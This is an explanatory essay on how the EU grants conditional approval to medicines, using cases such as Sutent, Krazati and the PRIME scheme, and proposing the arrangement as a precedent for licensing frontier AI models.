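# Conditional approval of medicines in the EU as a precedent for approving frontier AI

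## How the EU approves medicines, and what a conditional approval is

Before a company can sell a new medicine in the European Union, it must convince public authorities that the medicine works and is acceptably safe. That normally takes years of trials in patients, all finished before the first sale. Since 2006 the EU has also been able to grant some medicines a conditional marketing authorisation (conditional approval), which rests on less complete data than usual and is valid for one year at a time. In exchange, the company takes on binding duties, called specific obligations, to supply the missing data by set dates. Once the company has met them, the medicine can move to a standard marketing authorisation (standard approval), which carries no such duties. This move is called conversion.

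The first medicine to receive a conditional approval in the EU was Sutent (sunitinib), Pfizer's capsule for several cancers, including kidney cancer that has spread. Its history is short and well documented, and it involves most of the terms used in drug approval.

### What the trials measured

Drug developers number their trials by phase. In phase I, a small group of people take the medicine so that researchers can find a tolerable dose and watch for harm. In phase II, researchers look for signs that it works in patients who have the disease. Phase III trials are larger and usually compare the medicine with a placebo (a dummy treatment) or whatever patients would otherwise get. Phase IV trials come after approval.

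For kidney cancer, Pfizer's original application relied on two phase II trials, of 63 and 106 patients, all of whom had already been treated unsuccessfully with an older class of drugs. The European Medicines Agency's *Scientific Discussion* (2006), its assessors' report on the follow-up data, describes both as single-arm trials, meaning that every participant got the medicine and there was no comparison group. The main result was the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrank by a set amount. Pharmaceutical Business Review's *Pfizer's Sutent gets two conditional EU OKs* reports rates of 38% in one trial and 36.5% in the other. Fewer than 5% of such patients responded to chemotherapy alone. Advanced tumours seldom shrink without treatment, so even without a comparison group these figures were decent evidence that the drug attacked the cancer, though much weaker evidence that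 it would help anyone live longer.

Tumour shrinkage is a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for what patients care about, such as survival. Regulators accept surrogates largely because they can be measured sooner. A scan can show shrinkage within weeks, but researchers can't compare survival until enough patients have died.

Pfizer was already running a phase III trial in 750 patients who had not yet had any drug treatment for their kidney cancer. The trial randomly assigned half of them to Sutent and half to interferon alfa, the usual treatment at the time. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, apart from chance differences, so a later difference between them is evidence of the drug's effect. The main measure was again a surrogate, progression-free survival, which is the time until the cancer grew or the patient died. The trial was large enough to detect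 an increase in the median from 20 weeks to 27. The actual medians were 47.3 weeks on Sutent and 22.0 on interferon. At any given time, the risk of progression or death on Sutent was about two-fifths of the risk on interferon.

Patients and doctors knew who was taking which drug, which can bias how doctors read scans. An outside laboratory that did not know therefore read the scans as well. It counted a response in 27.5% of the Sutent group, compared with 36.5% counted by the treating doctors. Part of the gap arose because the laboratory still had 88 patients to assess, but it is still a reason to be cautious about response rates from trials without an outside check of the scans.

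At that stage, too few patients in the phase III trial had died, 49 on Sutent and 65 on interferon, for a meaningful comparison of survival. A later review article, *Sunitinib and other targeted therapies for renal cell carcinoma*, gives median survival as 26.4 months on Sutent and 21.8 on interferon, with a P value of 0.051, just above the conventional limit of 0.05. Sutent had more than doubled the time without progression, but median survival was only about a fifth longer. The survival comparison is hard to interpret because about two-thirds of the interferon patients went on to take Sutent or a related drug. Among patients who did not cross over to Sutent, the medians were 28 and 14 months, but that difference probably overstates the drug's benefit, since patients who die early never get the chance to switch. The surrogate, time without progression, correctly indicated the direction of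 the effect on survival, but the size of that effect is still hard to estimate.

Assessors use all of this to judge the benefit-risk balance, which is whether a medicine's benefits outweigh its harms in the approved use. The European Medicines Agency's *Sutent*, a summary for the public, lists fatigue, diarrhoea and high blood pressure among the side effects that affect more than one patient in ten, and heart failure, kidney failure and internal bleeding among the most serious. Those side effects would be unacceptable in a headache pill, but the assessors found that the benefits outweighed the risks in metastatic kidney cancer, for which five-year survival was 9.1% in American figures from the 1990s. The balance always depends on the use and the patients, so the same medicine could be acceptable for one disease but not another.

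### Who does what

The company designs and pays for the trials and files the application. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses it, and its Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP) adopts an opinion recommending for or against approval. The agency has at most 210 days for both steps, not counting pauses while the company answers questions. The European Commission then makes the legal decision, which applies throughout the EU. For Sutent, the CHMP gave its opinion on 27 April 2006 and the Commission granted the approval on 19 July.

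Approval lets a company sell a medicine but does not oblige anyone to pay for it. Patients' actual access often depends on pricing and reimbursement decisions that each country makes afterwards (Maksimova, van Thiel and colleagues, 2024, *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines*). A national health service, whose decisions the EMA does not control, can look at the same limited evidence that satisfied the CHMP and decline to fund a conditionally approved drug, or hold out for a lower price.

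### The possible outcomes

An application can end in four ways if the company doesn't withdraw it. The counts below come from the European Medicines Agency's *Human Medicines in 2025* (2026). The renewal terms come from *Fast to market vs robustness of data* (2024), a talk by the Norwegian regulator and CHMP member Eva Skovlund. Regulators use "comprehensive data" to mean the body of evidence that a standard approval normally requires.

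| Outcome | Data at entry | What follows | CHMP opinions, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard approval | Comprehensive | One renewal, after five years | 94 |
| Conditional approval | Less complete; the company is likely to supply the rest | Specific obligations with due dates; renewal every year | 8 |
| Approval under exceptional circumstances | Incomplete, and likely to stay so | Specific obligations and monitoring | 2 |
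| Refusal | Fail to show a positive benefit-risk balance | The company may request a re-examination within 15 days | 7 |

The approvals in the two middle rows look alike on the day they are granted, but differ in whether comprehensive data is expected later. A company gets approval under exceptional circumstances when such data will probably never exist because the disease is too rare, collecting the data would be unethical, or the science has gaps. With a conditional approval, the company promises to supply the data later. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 507/2006* (2006), which contains the detailed rules, states that such an approval should not remain conditional indefinitely.

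The refusal count understates how often applications fail, because a company that expects a refusal can withdraw first. Companies withdrew another 22 applications in 2025. In 2024, they withdrew eight before the CHMP reached an opinion, mostly because the data could not support an approval, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Key figures in 2024*.

A drug must meet four legal conditions to get a conditional approval, which is not a fallback for drugs that narrowly miss standard approval. One condition is patients' need, and another is that the benefit-risk balance must already look positive on the available data. In 2025 the CHMP recommended Duvyzat conditionally for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease, but gave a negative opinion on Elevidys for the same disease, although patients' need was equally great.

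Conditional approval is easy to confuse with accelerated assessment, a separate procedure that shortens the European Medicines Agency's maximum review time from 210 days to 150 without changing the evidence required. Conditional approval reduces the clinical data a company needs to enter the market but does not change the review timetable. A medicine can have both, but only three of the first 30 conditional approvals also had accelerated assessment, according to *Conditional marketing authorisation*, the agency's report on the first ten years.

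The same report shows that the conditional route did not make reviews quicker. When the company asked for conditional approval from the outset, the review took 347 days on average, including pauses, compared with 333 days for all positive opinions in 2015. The route saves time by letting companies apply before the later trials have finished. For the first 30 medicines, the EMA put the average wait for comprehensive data at about four years, during which patients take a drug that regulators know less about than usual.

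### The law, and how use has grown

The legal basis for conditional approval is Article 14(7) of *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004*, the act that governs the EMA and EU-wide approvals. The article, which took effect in November 2005, created a renewable one-year approval subject to specific obligations. Commission Regulation 507/2006 set out the conditions and procedures in April 2006. It limits the route to medicines for seriously debilitating or life-threatening diseases, medicines for public health emergencies, and orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. Except in emergencies, only the clinical data may be incomplete, and laboratory and manufacturing data must meet the normal standard.

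The CHMP recommended Sutent within weeks of the new rules taking effect. The company's specific obligation was to submit the final analysis of the 750-patient trial. It did so, and the Commission converted the conditional approval to a standard one on 11 January 2007, less than six months after granting it.

Timing explains much of that speed. The trial had finished recruiting in October 2005, before the conditional route had its detailed rules, and the CHMP had already seen interim results when it gave its first opinion. The trial was also an imperfect match for the conditional approval, which covered kidney-cancer patients whose earlier treatment had failed. The trial had enrolled patients who had not yet been treated, so its results widened the approved use as well as supporting it. And although Pink Sheet's *Pfizer's Sutent Gains First European Conditional Approval Recommendation* said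 the arrangement was meant to gather additional survival data, the analysis that Pfizer filed showed a clear result on progression but not yet on survival. Conversion means that a company has met its specific obligations, though some of what doctors and patients want to know may still be unanswered.

These rules are being phased out. The European Parliament gave its final approval to a reform of EU medicines law on 25 November 2026, and the new Regulation (EU) 2026/2648, which replaces the 2004 one, appeared in the Official Journal on 3 December. EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), from a European network for research on children's medicines, gives 23 December 2026 as the date of entry into force and December 2028 as the date from which most provisions apply. According to Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica, que se aplicará en su mayoría* (2026), the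 new Regulation will cut the EMA's standard review from 210 days to 180 and reduce the agency's committees for human medicines from five to two, keeping the CHMP. A few parts apply immediately, including measures against shortages and controlled test settings for products that could not otherwise reach approval. The older rules still apply for most purposes, and every conditional approval to date was granted under them.

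Use of the route has grown a good deal since Sutent. The EU had granted 30 conditional approvals by the end of June 2016, about three a year. By the end of 2023, Maksimova and colleagues counted 89, of which 42 dated from the last four years. Seven of those 42 were COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. Without them the rate for 2020 to 2023 was still close to nine a year, so the pandemic does not explain the rise. Since then the numbers have flattened: the European Medicines Agency's *Key achievements in 2024* lists eight conditional recommendations, and the 2025 figure was eight again. (The last two figures count the CHMP's recommendations, the earlier ones the Commission's decisions, so they do not add up exactly.)

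Conditional approval is a regular route to market for new drugs. It accounted for only eight of the 104 positive opinions in 2025, but 51 of the 104 went to generics and biosimilars, which are copies or near-copies of medicines already on the market, and only 38 to medicines with a new active substance. The route is used most for cancer drugs, which made up just over half of the first 30 conditional approvals and six of the eight recommendations in 2025.

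The same bargain appeals to people who want approval regulation for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the leading edge of capability. Approval regulation bars a product from release until a public authority has judged the results of prescribed tests. This is difficult for AI because some of what matters about a model emerges only after large numbers of people have used it, for purposes its developer did not foresee. An authority that insisted on complete evidence might never approve anything, but if it accepted whatever evidence was ready at launch, it would have little leverage over the developer afterwards. Conditional approval offers an established middle course, with a licence that expires, published duties with deadlines, and an authority that can refuse to renew. The analogy between a model and a cancer drug is imperfect, but conditional approval also comes with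 twenty years of records on how companies and regulators behave under such terms, which a scheme designed from scratch for AI would lack.

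## Deciding whether a medicine may be approved early

A company that wants a conditional approval must show that its medicine belongs to one of the legally eligible categories and meets all four conditions in Article 4 of Commission Regulation 507/2006. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the scientific application and the practical arrangements* (2016) explains how the CHMP interprets both requirements. If a medicine fails any of the four conditions and does not qualify for a standard approval either, the committee recommends refusal.

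### Which medicines are in scope

A medicine needs to fit only one of the three categories. The broadest covers diseases that are life-threatening or seriously debilitating. A company can show a threat to life fairly easily, with figures on mortality and life expectancy. Serious debilitation is harder to define, so the agency wants evidence, in numbers where possible, that the disease has a major effect on patients' daily functioning, whether early or late in the disease. Death or serious debilitation must also be common among the patients who would take the drug, so a usually mild disease that occasionally turns severe would not qualify.

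A medicine for emergencies qualifies if the World Health Organization or the EU has formally recognised the threat to public health. An orphan medicine qualifies by its orphan status, and the company only has to attach the Commission's decision granting that status. For example, Ojemda, an orphan medicine for the most common type of brain tumour in children, received conditional approval on 20 April 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Conditional drug approval marks pivotal moment in new EU health assessments*.

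Most medicines have qualified for conditional approval because of the severity of the disease they target. According to the European Medicines Agency's ten-year report, 24 of the first 30 conditional approvals qualified on this basis, and 11 of those were also orphan medicines. Three more qualified through orphan status alone, and the remaining three were vaccines against pandemic influenza.

When the rules were still a draft, Prescrire, a French drug bulletin, accepted the route for orphan medicines and emergencies but called the category for serious disease "far too wide-ranging". The category is wide, since it includes most cancers, but being in scope gives a company no right to approval, so how strict the route is depends on the four conditions. Prescrire also found those conditions vague. By its account, the draft asked companies to demonstrate a "presumed" positive risk-benefit balance,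 whereas the regulation as adopted requires that the balance is positive.

### A positive balance on thinner data

The benefit-risk balance has the same legal definition for a conditional approval as for a standard one. The CHMP may accept less clinical evidence, but a drug does not qualify just because its balance might prove positive once the trials are complete.

*Expedited approval pathways in the EU*, a 2024 talk in which the Swedish regulator Filip Josephson gave his personal views, lists three ways a trial can fall short of the usual standard: it measured an imperfect surrogate, it had too few patients, or it had no randomised comparison group. The evidence required also varies with the disease. The CHMP usually treats single-arm data as incomplete for common cancers, but is readier to accept them as comprehensive for rare ones. The same trial design can therefore lead to a conditional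 approval for one cancer and a standard approval for another.

A company that relies on a surrogate endpoint must show that the surrogate is reasonably likely to predict a benefit patients would notice. It must also discuss how certain that link is and why the remaining doubt is acceptable. If the surrogate is fully validated and further proof of benefit is unnecessary, a standard approval may be appropriate.

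Under the guideline, the CHMP has to weigh a medicine's benefits against both the harms seen in the trials and the risks that come from the missing data. Nobody can estimate those extra risks precisely, so the agency expects the early results to point to a compelling benefit, and the apparent effect has to be larger when more data are missing. A small trial showing a modest effect is therefore a weak basis for conditional approval, even if the average result is slightly favourable.

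In practice, the evidence has often been better than a single uncontrolled trial. For half of the first 30 medicines, the evidence included at least one phase III study. About three in five of the main studies assigned patients to treatments at random, though a similar share were open-label, so doctors and patients knew which treatment each patient was getting. Just over half of the main studies measured a response rate rather than an outcome patients would feel.

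### Completing the data, and the need for the drug

The CHMP must also find it likely that the company will deliver comprehensive data. For each study it proposes to finish after approval, the company describes the patients, the comparison, the measurements and the milestones, and discusses whether the study is feasible. The agency worries in particular that recruitment will slow once the drug is on sale, or that patients and doctors will find out who is getting which treatment. It encourages companies to discuss these plans with it before applying. The committee can refuse an application solely because it does not expect the studies to finish in good time.

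The medicine must also meet an unmet medical need. This means that the EU has no satisfactory treatment for the disease, or that the new medicine offers a "major therapeutic advantage" over existing treatments. For 16 of the first 30 conditional approvals, the main argument was that patients had no satisfactory treatment or very few options. For nine, it was that the new medicine worked better or was safer than existing ones. Convenience counts only in exceptional cases, such as when patients can take the new medicine at home but the alternative requires a hospital stay.

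A medical need still counts as unmet if a rival drug has only a conditional approval, because that drug's benefit is unconfirmed. A second medicine for the same disease can therefore qualify if the data suggest that it will meet the need at least as well. Otherwise the first company with preliminary data could block the early approval of a better drug.

Proving a major advantage is difficult for many companies that use this route. Under the guideline, the proof should normally come from randomised trials, but a company that applies with a single-arm trial has no randomised comparison. According to Josephson, companies generally have to compare results across separate trials, whose patients may differ in age, health or earlier treatment. For cancer drugs, the CHMP traditionally inferred an advantage when clearly more patients responded than on existing drugs. It could also accept a similar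 response rate if the drug worked by a new mechanism or had different side effects. By 2024 a new mechanism no longer counted as an advantage by default, and the committee expected the company to argue why it should. In Josephson's summary, uncertainty about this requirement was growing.

### Is it better to approve now or wait?

The last condition is that the public health benefit of having the medicine immediately outweighs the risk from the missing data. The company has to compare approval now with approval when comprehensive data should be ready, using numbers as far as it can. Banzi, Gerardi and colleagues (2017), in *Conditional approval of medicines by the EMA*, write that every expedited route assumes the benefit of early access outweighs this risk. They add that the same assumption applies to some extent to all licensed drugs, since no drug has complete information when it is approved.

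As an invented example of the comparison, suppose that a drug would treat 1,000 patients a year. Each patient gains 0.5 life-years on average if the drug works, and loses 0.2 life-years to side effects if it does not. A full trial will establish whether the drug works, but it takes 4 years. The regulator can approve the drug now and withdraw it if the trial fails, or wait for the result.

If the trial reports on time, the choice affects only the 4,000 patients who fall ill while it is running:

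- If the drug works, approving now gains 4,000 × 0.5 = 2,000 life-years.
- If it does not, approving now loses 4,000 × 0.2 = 800 life-years.
- If *p* is the probability that it works, the expected net gain is 2,000*p* − 800(1 − *p*).
- The gain is zero when 2,800*p* = 800, so approval breaks even at *p* = 0.286, or about 29%.
- At a 60% chance that the drug works, the net gain is 1,200 − 320 = 880 life-years.

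The 29% threshold does not depend on the number of patients or the length of the trial. It is 0.2 divided by 0.7, the point above which the drug's expected benefit to an individual patient exceeds its expected harm. In this simple case, any drug with a positive expected balance is worth approving early, so a drug that meets the first condition also meets the fourth.

But early approval can slow the trial down. Patients who can get a drug from their doctor have less reason to join a study that may assign them to something else. *Putting the substance in substantial evidence* (Krebs, Bubela and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about therapies that are already widely available. Suppose that approval delays the result by 3 years, to year 7. If the drug works, the gain compared with waiting is still 2,000 life-years, because patients would have had the drug from year 4 if regulators had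 waited. But if it doesn't work, 7,000 patients take it before anyone finds out, and they lose 7,000 × 0.2 = 1,400 life-years. The net gain is 2,000*p* − 1,400(1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* is 1,400 ÷ 3,400, or about 41%. At a 60% chance of working, the net gain is 1,200 − 560 = 640 life-years.

The last column below adds a worse case, in which the trial never reports and the drug stays on the market for ten years.

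| Invented example | Result in year 4 | Result in year 7 | No result, ten years on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained if the drug works | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Life-years lost if it does not | 800 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| Break-even chance that it works | 29% | 41% | 50% |
| Net gain at a 60% chance | 880 | 640 | 400 |

With a three-year delay, approving a drug early when it has a 35% chance of working would do more harm than good, even though the expected balance for each patient is positive. The fourth condition matters in such cases, and it depends heavily on the second because the case for early approval weakens with every year that the evidence is late.

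The example assumes that every patient gets the drug at once, that the regulator withdraws a failed drug immediately, and that somebody knows the probability that the drug works. The last assumption is the least realistic, because regulators have no agreed way to turn a 40% response rate in a hundred patients into a probability that the drug prolongs survival.

Krebs and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which patients do better if approval waits for a trial. The new treatment has a 65% chance of curing a patient, compared with 55% for the usual one, but both figures are uncertain. Delaying approval for two years to run the trial loses patients about 127 years of good health. The better evidence then gains them about 435 years over the following decade, because fewer people get the inferior treatment. The trial comes out well ahead because the alternative in this case is to approve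 the drug and never do the research. Conditional approval is meant to provide both early access and the research, and it loses its advantage if the research is not done. One way to protect the research is to take the early and final results from the same randomised trial, as *A Statistical Concept for Conditional Marketing Authorisation* proposed in 2026.

### Krazati: two answers from one trial

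In 2023 the CHMP refused the lung cancer drug Krazati (adagrasib), then recommended it less than four months later based on the same main study. Krazati is a tablet from Mirati Therapeutics for advanced tumours that have a mutation called KRAS G12C and have got worse after earlier treatment. In a single-arm trial of 116 patients, tumours shrank in 41.4%, and half of those responses lasted at least 8.5 months. The standard alternative was docetaxel, a chemotherapy given by infusion.

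Krazati was clearly within the scope of conditional approval, and according to Fierce Pharma's *EU regulator changes its mind on Mirati's KRAS inhibitor Krazati*, the committee also acknowledged that its benefits outweighed its risks. But a similar drug, sotorasib, already had a conditional approval based on a 37.1% response rate. Its confirmatory trial had just found that patients went a median of 5.6 months without their cancer progressing, compared with 4.5 months on docetaxel. The European Medicines Agency called that difference clinically marginal in its assessment report on Krazati. A majority of the committee doubted that Krazati, with a similar mechanism and response rate, would do much better. According to the agency's *Refusal of the marketing authorisation for Krazati (adagrasib)* (2023), the formal grounds were that Mirati had not shown that the drug met an unmet need, or that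 patients should have it before the remaining data arrived.

Mirati asked for a re-examination. It pointed out that Krazati's response rate was three times the 13.2% seen with docetaxel, and argued that sotorasib was a poor guide to Krazati because the two drugs behave differently in the body. Krazati has a half-life of 23 hours, compared with 5 for sotorasib, and it reaches the brain, where it had shrunk tumours in 42% of a group of 19 patients. Mirati also quoted the guideline on improvements to patient care, arguing that patients can take Krazati tablets at home. Its indirect comparison with sotorasib, adjusted for differences between the patients, favoured Krazati, though the company admitted that such comparisons can be biased.

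The CHMP consulted a group of cancer specialists and changed its mind. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Approval of the marketing authorisation for Krazati (adagrasib)* (2023), it now considered the sotorasib results not necessarily relevant. It also counted the tablet form and the different side effects as advantages over docetaxel, though in July it had found these insufficient.

Both decisions are defensible. When a drug has no comparative data of its own, it is reasonable to consider a trial of its closest relative, and the July majority had good reason to be cautious. But nobody yet knew whether the differences between the two molecules mattered. A randomised comparison with docetaxel was already under way, and the company had to submit its results after approval. The case shows how much the conditions on unmet need and immediate availability depend on judgement, even when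 the committee is considering the same trial.

### How applications fail

Krazati's first refusal was unusual, because most failed attempts are judged to have a negative benefit-risk balance. The European Medicines Agency counted 22 unsuccessful attempts alongside the 30 approvals in the route's first ten years. The 22 are applications that received a negative opinion, or that the company withdrew after at least one round of assessment, where the CHMP's latest report had discussed conditional approval. The committee judged the balance to be negative in 19 of them. It sometimes cited other conditions as well, though never as the only grounds for turning a drug down: four times that early access was not worth the risk, twice that the drug would not meet an unmet need, and once that the company was unlikely to deliver comprehensive data.

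No single reason for a negative balance stood out. Some drugs had failed in an efficacy study. Others had inconclusive results, too little data overall, a particular safety problem or trials with unreliable methods. Sixteen of the 22 had orphan status, which makes a medicine eligible to be considered for conditional approval but evidently does little to help it get approved.

The other three failures were linked applications for Vynfinit, a drug for ovarian cancer, and two products for identifying the patients who might benefit from it. The companies withdrew them in 2014 after the CHMP had recommended approval. Vynfinit had looked promising in a study of 162 women, and a confirmatory trial was already running. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Vynfinit*, preliminary results from that trial arrived before the European Commission had decided, and they could not confirm any benefit,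 so the company stopped the trial and withdrew the application. If the results had come a few months later, Vynfinit would probably have been on sale. The case shows that a committee can apply the conditions properly and still recommend a drug that turns out not to help.

A more recent study, *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals* (Pennings, Boruah and Zwiers, 2026), examined 47 full applications for new medicines that failed between 2021 and 2025, including applications for standard approval. The CHMP gave a negative opinion on 16, and companies withdrew the other 31. The authors work for a regulatory consultancy, which has an interest in showing that better preparation improves the chance of approval, but they took their data from the agency's public documents.

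| Problem the CHMP raised | Refused (16) | Withdrawn (31) |
|---|---|---|
| Any clinical concern | 16 | 28 |
| Study design | 13 | 23 |
| Insufficient evidence that the drug works | 13 | 20 |
| Safety | 8 | 12 |
| Conditions for conditional approval not met | 3 | 7 |

An application can appear in several rows. The conditions for conditional approval came up in 10 of the 47 cases, and the condition most often unmet was again the positive balance. Pennings and colleagues attribute many of the clinical problems to choices the companies had made years earlier. Some ran a single-arm trial where a randomised one was feasible. Others relied on a surrogate with no established link to patients' health, or picked out a favourable subgroup after seeing the results. Some applied too early, which the authors put down to competition, pressure from investors or misjudged readiness.

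Twelve of the 16 refused companies asked for a re-examination, and none succeeded. But the study included only medicines that ended without an approval, which excludes any refusal that the CHMP later reversed, so these figures don't show whether Krazati's reversal was unusual.

### Is the route a rescue for weak applications?

Companies requested only 14 of the first 30 conditional approvals when they filed. The idea came up during the review in another 14 cases, and at re-examination in the other two. This has led to criticism that conditional approval is a consolation prize for companies whose data are too weak for a standard approval.

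Neither regulators nor the industry dismissed the complaint. EFPIA (2015), the European drug companies' federation, cited a survey of 11 cancer drugs which found that the conditional route often came up late in the review of an ordinary application, making it a "rescue option". A year later Florian Schmidt, a European Commission official, used the same phrase. Pink Sheet's *EU Conditional Approval Should Be A Drug Development Tool* reports his view that companies should plan for the route from the start rather than turn to it when they lack the data for full approval.

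Switching to the conditional route late in the review does not lower the standard a medicine must meet. The CHMP can propose a conditional approval itself, normally in the list of questions it sends on day 120, and the company must then show that the medicine meets all four conditions, as if it had requested this route at the outset. Some companies that switched late presumably believed their data were complete and learned that the committee disagreed. For them, conditional approval was stricter than the approval they had wanted, because it added duties and a yearly renewal.

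The ten-year figures give this reply some support. When companies requested conditional approval at filing, 14 attempts succeeded and 14 failed. When the idea arose later, 16 succeeded and eight failed. If the later attempts had mostly been desperate, they should have failed more often. The comparison probably makes them look somewhat stronger than they were, because the CHMP is likely to suggest conditional approval only when it already sees some merit in the drug.

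Ataluren, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, is a harder case for the defenders. According to *The challenges of access to innovative medicines with limited evidence*, its conditional approval was based on the context and a reasonable safety record, without conclusive evidence from the main trials that the drug worked. On that account, the CHMP accepted limited data and also a doubtful product, which the first condition should exclude. One case cannot show that the committee does this often, but it does show that the committee can interpret "positive" loosely when patients have no other treatment.

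Late requests also cause delays. Compared with reviews in which the company asked for the conditional route at the start, reviews took 76 days longer on average when the route came up partway through, and 137 days longer when it came up at re-examination. The company and the CHMP must also agree on the follow-up studies and their deadlines while the review is running. A company that designed its trials for a standard approval may have no suitable study under way, and in the invented example above, a three-year delay to the trial removed more than a quarter of the benefit of approving early.

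## Planning the evidence before an application: PRIME and the adaptive pathways pilot

Many of the failures that Pennings and colleagues studied began with a poor choice of trial design. The CHMP usually judges a trial only after it has ended. It can then refuse the drug, accept the weakness or require another study, and each option has a drawback for patients. The EMA has therefore tried to influence trial plans while companies can still change them.

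The EMA's basic tool is scientific advice, in which it answers developers' questions about how to design their studies. Developers asked for it 647 times in 2025, according to the agency's *KEY FIGURES IN 2025*. Two schemes went further. PRIME, short for priority medicines, began in March 2016 and gives developers of selected medicines early and repeated advice. In the adaptive pathways pilot, which ran from 2014 to 2016, the agency tried to plan a medicine's whole route, from a first approval for a small group of patients to wider use later.

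### Who gets into PRIME

PRIME is open to medicines that have no EU approval yet and could do much to meet an unmet medical need. According to the EMA's *PRIME* web page, most companies need proof of concept to enter, meaning early results in patients which suggest that the medicine works and could make a real difference to their health. Academic groups and small or medium-sized companies can enter earlier with proof of principle, which requires convincing results in a relevant laboratory or animal model and a first trial in people showing that a tolerable dose gets enough of the drug into the body.

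The EMA normally turns medicines away from PRIME if they are at an advanced stage of development, because advice can no longer change much. It also wants some sign that the drug works, so companies have only a short time in which to apply. Companies put this window at six to nine months in an industry survey reported in *PRIME*, the EMA's review of the scheme's first five years. The EMA received only 18 requests through the early route in those five years and accepted four. It is hard to show promise without clinical data, because animal tests often predict poorly what a drug will do in patients.

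Between March 2016 and June 2021 the EMA received 384 requests to join PRIME and accepted 95 (25%). It accepted 33% of requests from larger companies, 19% from small and medium-sized ones, and none from the five academic applicants. The EMA suggests that larger companies may do better because they can choose their best candidate from several and are better prepared to apply. Gene, cell and tissue therapies made up 27% of the requests but 46% of the medicines accepted, which the agency attributes to their specific mechanisms and strong early evidence.

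The acceptance rate has risen only a little since then. *Continuous evolution of the PRIME scheme* (Cunningham, 2026), by the scheme's coordinator at the EMA, gives yearly counts that add up to 172 requests granted and 442 denied by mid-2026, or 28% granted. An industry representative quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, called a rate like this too stringent and the agency's view of unmet need too narrow. But according to the five-year review, the EMA denied requests for lack of unmet need only in exceptional cases. More often, the data did not show convincingly that the medicine could meet the need, or the request came too early or too late.

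Regulators often disagree about early promise. By the end of 2020, developers had made 151 requests to both PRIME and a similar American scheme, breakthrough therapy designation, and the two agencies reached the same decision on 93 of them. Their different entry criteria must explain some of the disagreement, but a company cannot rely on acceptance by one agency to predict acceptance by the other.

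### What an accepted medicine gets

The EMA assigns each PRIME medicine a contact person at once and a lead assessor, called a rapporteur, within a month. The rapporteur sits on the CHMP or on the EMA's committee for gene, cell and tissue therapies, and normally later leads the review of the company's application. Three or four months after acceptance, the agency holds a kick-off meeting, where the rapporteur and experts from several committees go through the whole development plan and suggest when the company should seek advice.

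The company then receives scientific advice at each major step. It might ask whether tumour shrinkage would be acceptable as the main result, which treatment the comparison group should get, or how to analyse the data. It can depart from the advice, but should be ready to justify doing so when it applies for approval. Patients, the US regulator and the national bodies that assess whether a medicine is worth paying for can also take part.

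About a year before filing, the company and the EMA hold a submission readiness meeting to check whether the company has followed the advice and what evidence is still missing. Between April 2023 and March 2025, the EMA tested this meeting, a document for tracking unresolved problems, and a faster form of scientific advice (EMA, 2026). The faster advice took an average of 50 days instead of 80, mostly because staff checked the paperwork sooner. The agency has now made all three permanent, according to its *New PRIME tools to accelerate development of medicines in the EU*.

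A medicine accepted into PRIME must still meet the usual requirements for a standard or conditional approval. In a rolling review, which the EMA used for COVID-19 vaccines, the agency examines data before the full application arrives, but it does not assess trial results at PRIME's readiness meeting. By mid-2021, 21 applications for approval of PRIME medicines had concluded. The CHMP had recommended 18 of the medicines for approval and refused one, and companies had withdrawn two. Ten of the 18 approvals were conditional, seven were standard and one was under exceptional circumstances.

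### Has early planning saved time?

The EMA decided before its five-year review that it could not reliably measure whether PRIME shortens development. Trials take longer in some diseases than in others, and the agency had too few comparable medicines inside and outside the scheme. Instead, it measured what happened after filing, comparing PRIME medicines with others that had also started under accelerated assessment and received a CHMP opinion between 2018 and mid-2021.

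| | PRIME (16 medicines) | Others (23 medicines) |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of scientific advice, average | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Time the assessors worked, average | 166 days | 166 days |
| Pauses while the company answered questions, average | 91 days | 140 days |
| The same, small and medium-sized companies | 97 days (4 medicines) | 298 days (5 medicines) |
| The same, larger companies | 89 days (12 medicines) | 99 days (18 medicines) |
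| Major objections, average | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Kept the accelerated timetable to the end | 7 | 8 |

Companies in PRIME needed 49 fewer days on average to answer the assessors' questions. Most of that gap comes from small and medium-sized companies. Among larger companies the difference was 10 days. The comparison included only nine medicines from small and medium-sized companies, so one or two very slow companies outside PRIME could account for much of the gap. It is plausible that advice helps inexperienced developers most, but these figures are weak evidence for it.

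Medicines from PRIME also received conditional approval more often (8 of 16) than the other medicines that the CHMP recommended (4 of 22). The EMA estimates that the eight could reach patients 3.75 years earlier on average than if it had required comprehensive data first. It calculated this as the time from approval to the due date of the last specific obligation, assuming that companies deliver on time. The figure therefore measures the time saved by conditional approval, with or without PRIME.

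The EMA hopes that early planning will lead fewer companies to switch to the conditional route during the review, but the evidence is discouraging. Six of the eight companies had discussed conditional approval with the agency when they took scientific advice, yet only three requested it in their applications. Perhaps the others still hoped that the CHMP would accept their data as comprehensive.

### Can the agency advise a company and then judge it?

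A rapporteur can spend years helping a company design its trials and then lead the assessment of the results. Even a conscientious assessor may find it hard to call a trial inadequate after endorsing its design. A company that has done what the agency suggested will feel entitled to approval. Because the EMA presents PRIME as a way to get medicines to patients sooner, a refusal can look like a failure of the scheme as well as of the drug.

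The European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, examined the EMA's contacts with companies before they file applications. In 2019 she urged the agency to separate, as far as possible, the staff and experts who advise a company from those who later assess its medicine. PRIME has since brought the two groups closer together. In the trial of faster advice, the rapporteur's team, which leads the later assessment, took part in all 12 procedures. The EMA regards this as a strength because assessors who already know a medicine can prepare better for the application.

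The agency has several safeguards. It advises companies on how to produce evidence, but doesn't judge that evidence until they apply. The formal advice comes through a working party of experts rather than from the rapporteur alone, and the whole CHMP decides on the final opinion. Regulators who answered the survey for the five-year review also stressed the need to record contacts with companies. More broadly, the EMA argues that early advice spares patients from trials that could never answer the question. An agency that gave no early advice would avoid the conflict of interest, but it would receive more applications based on useless trials.

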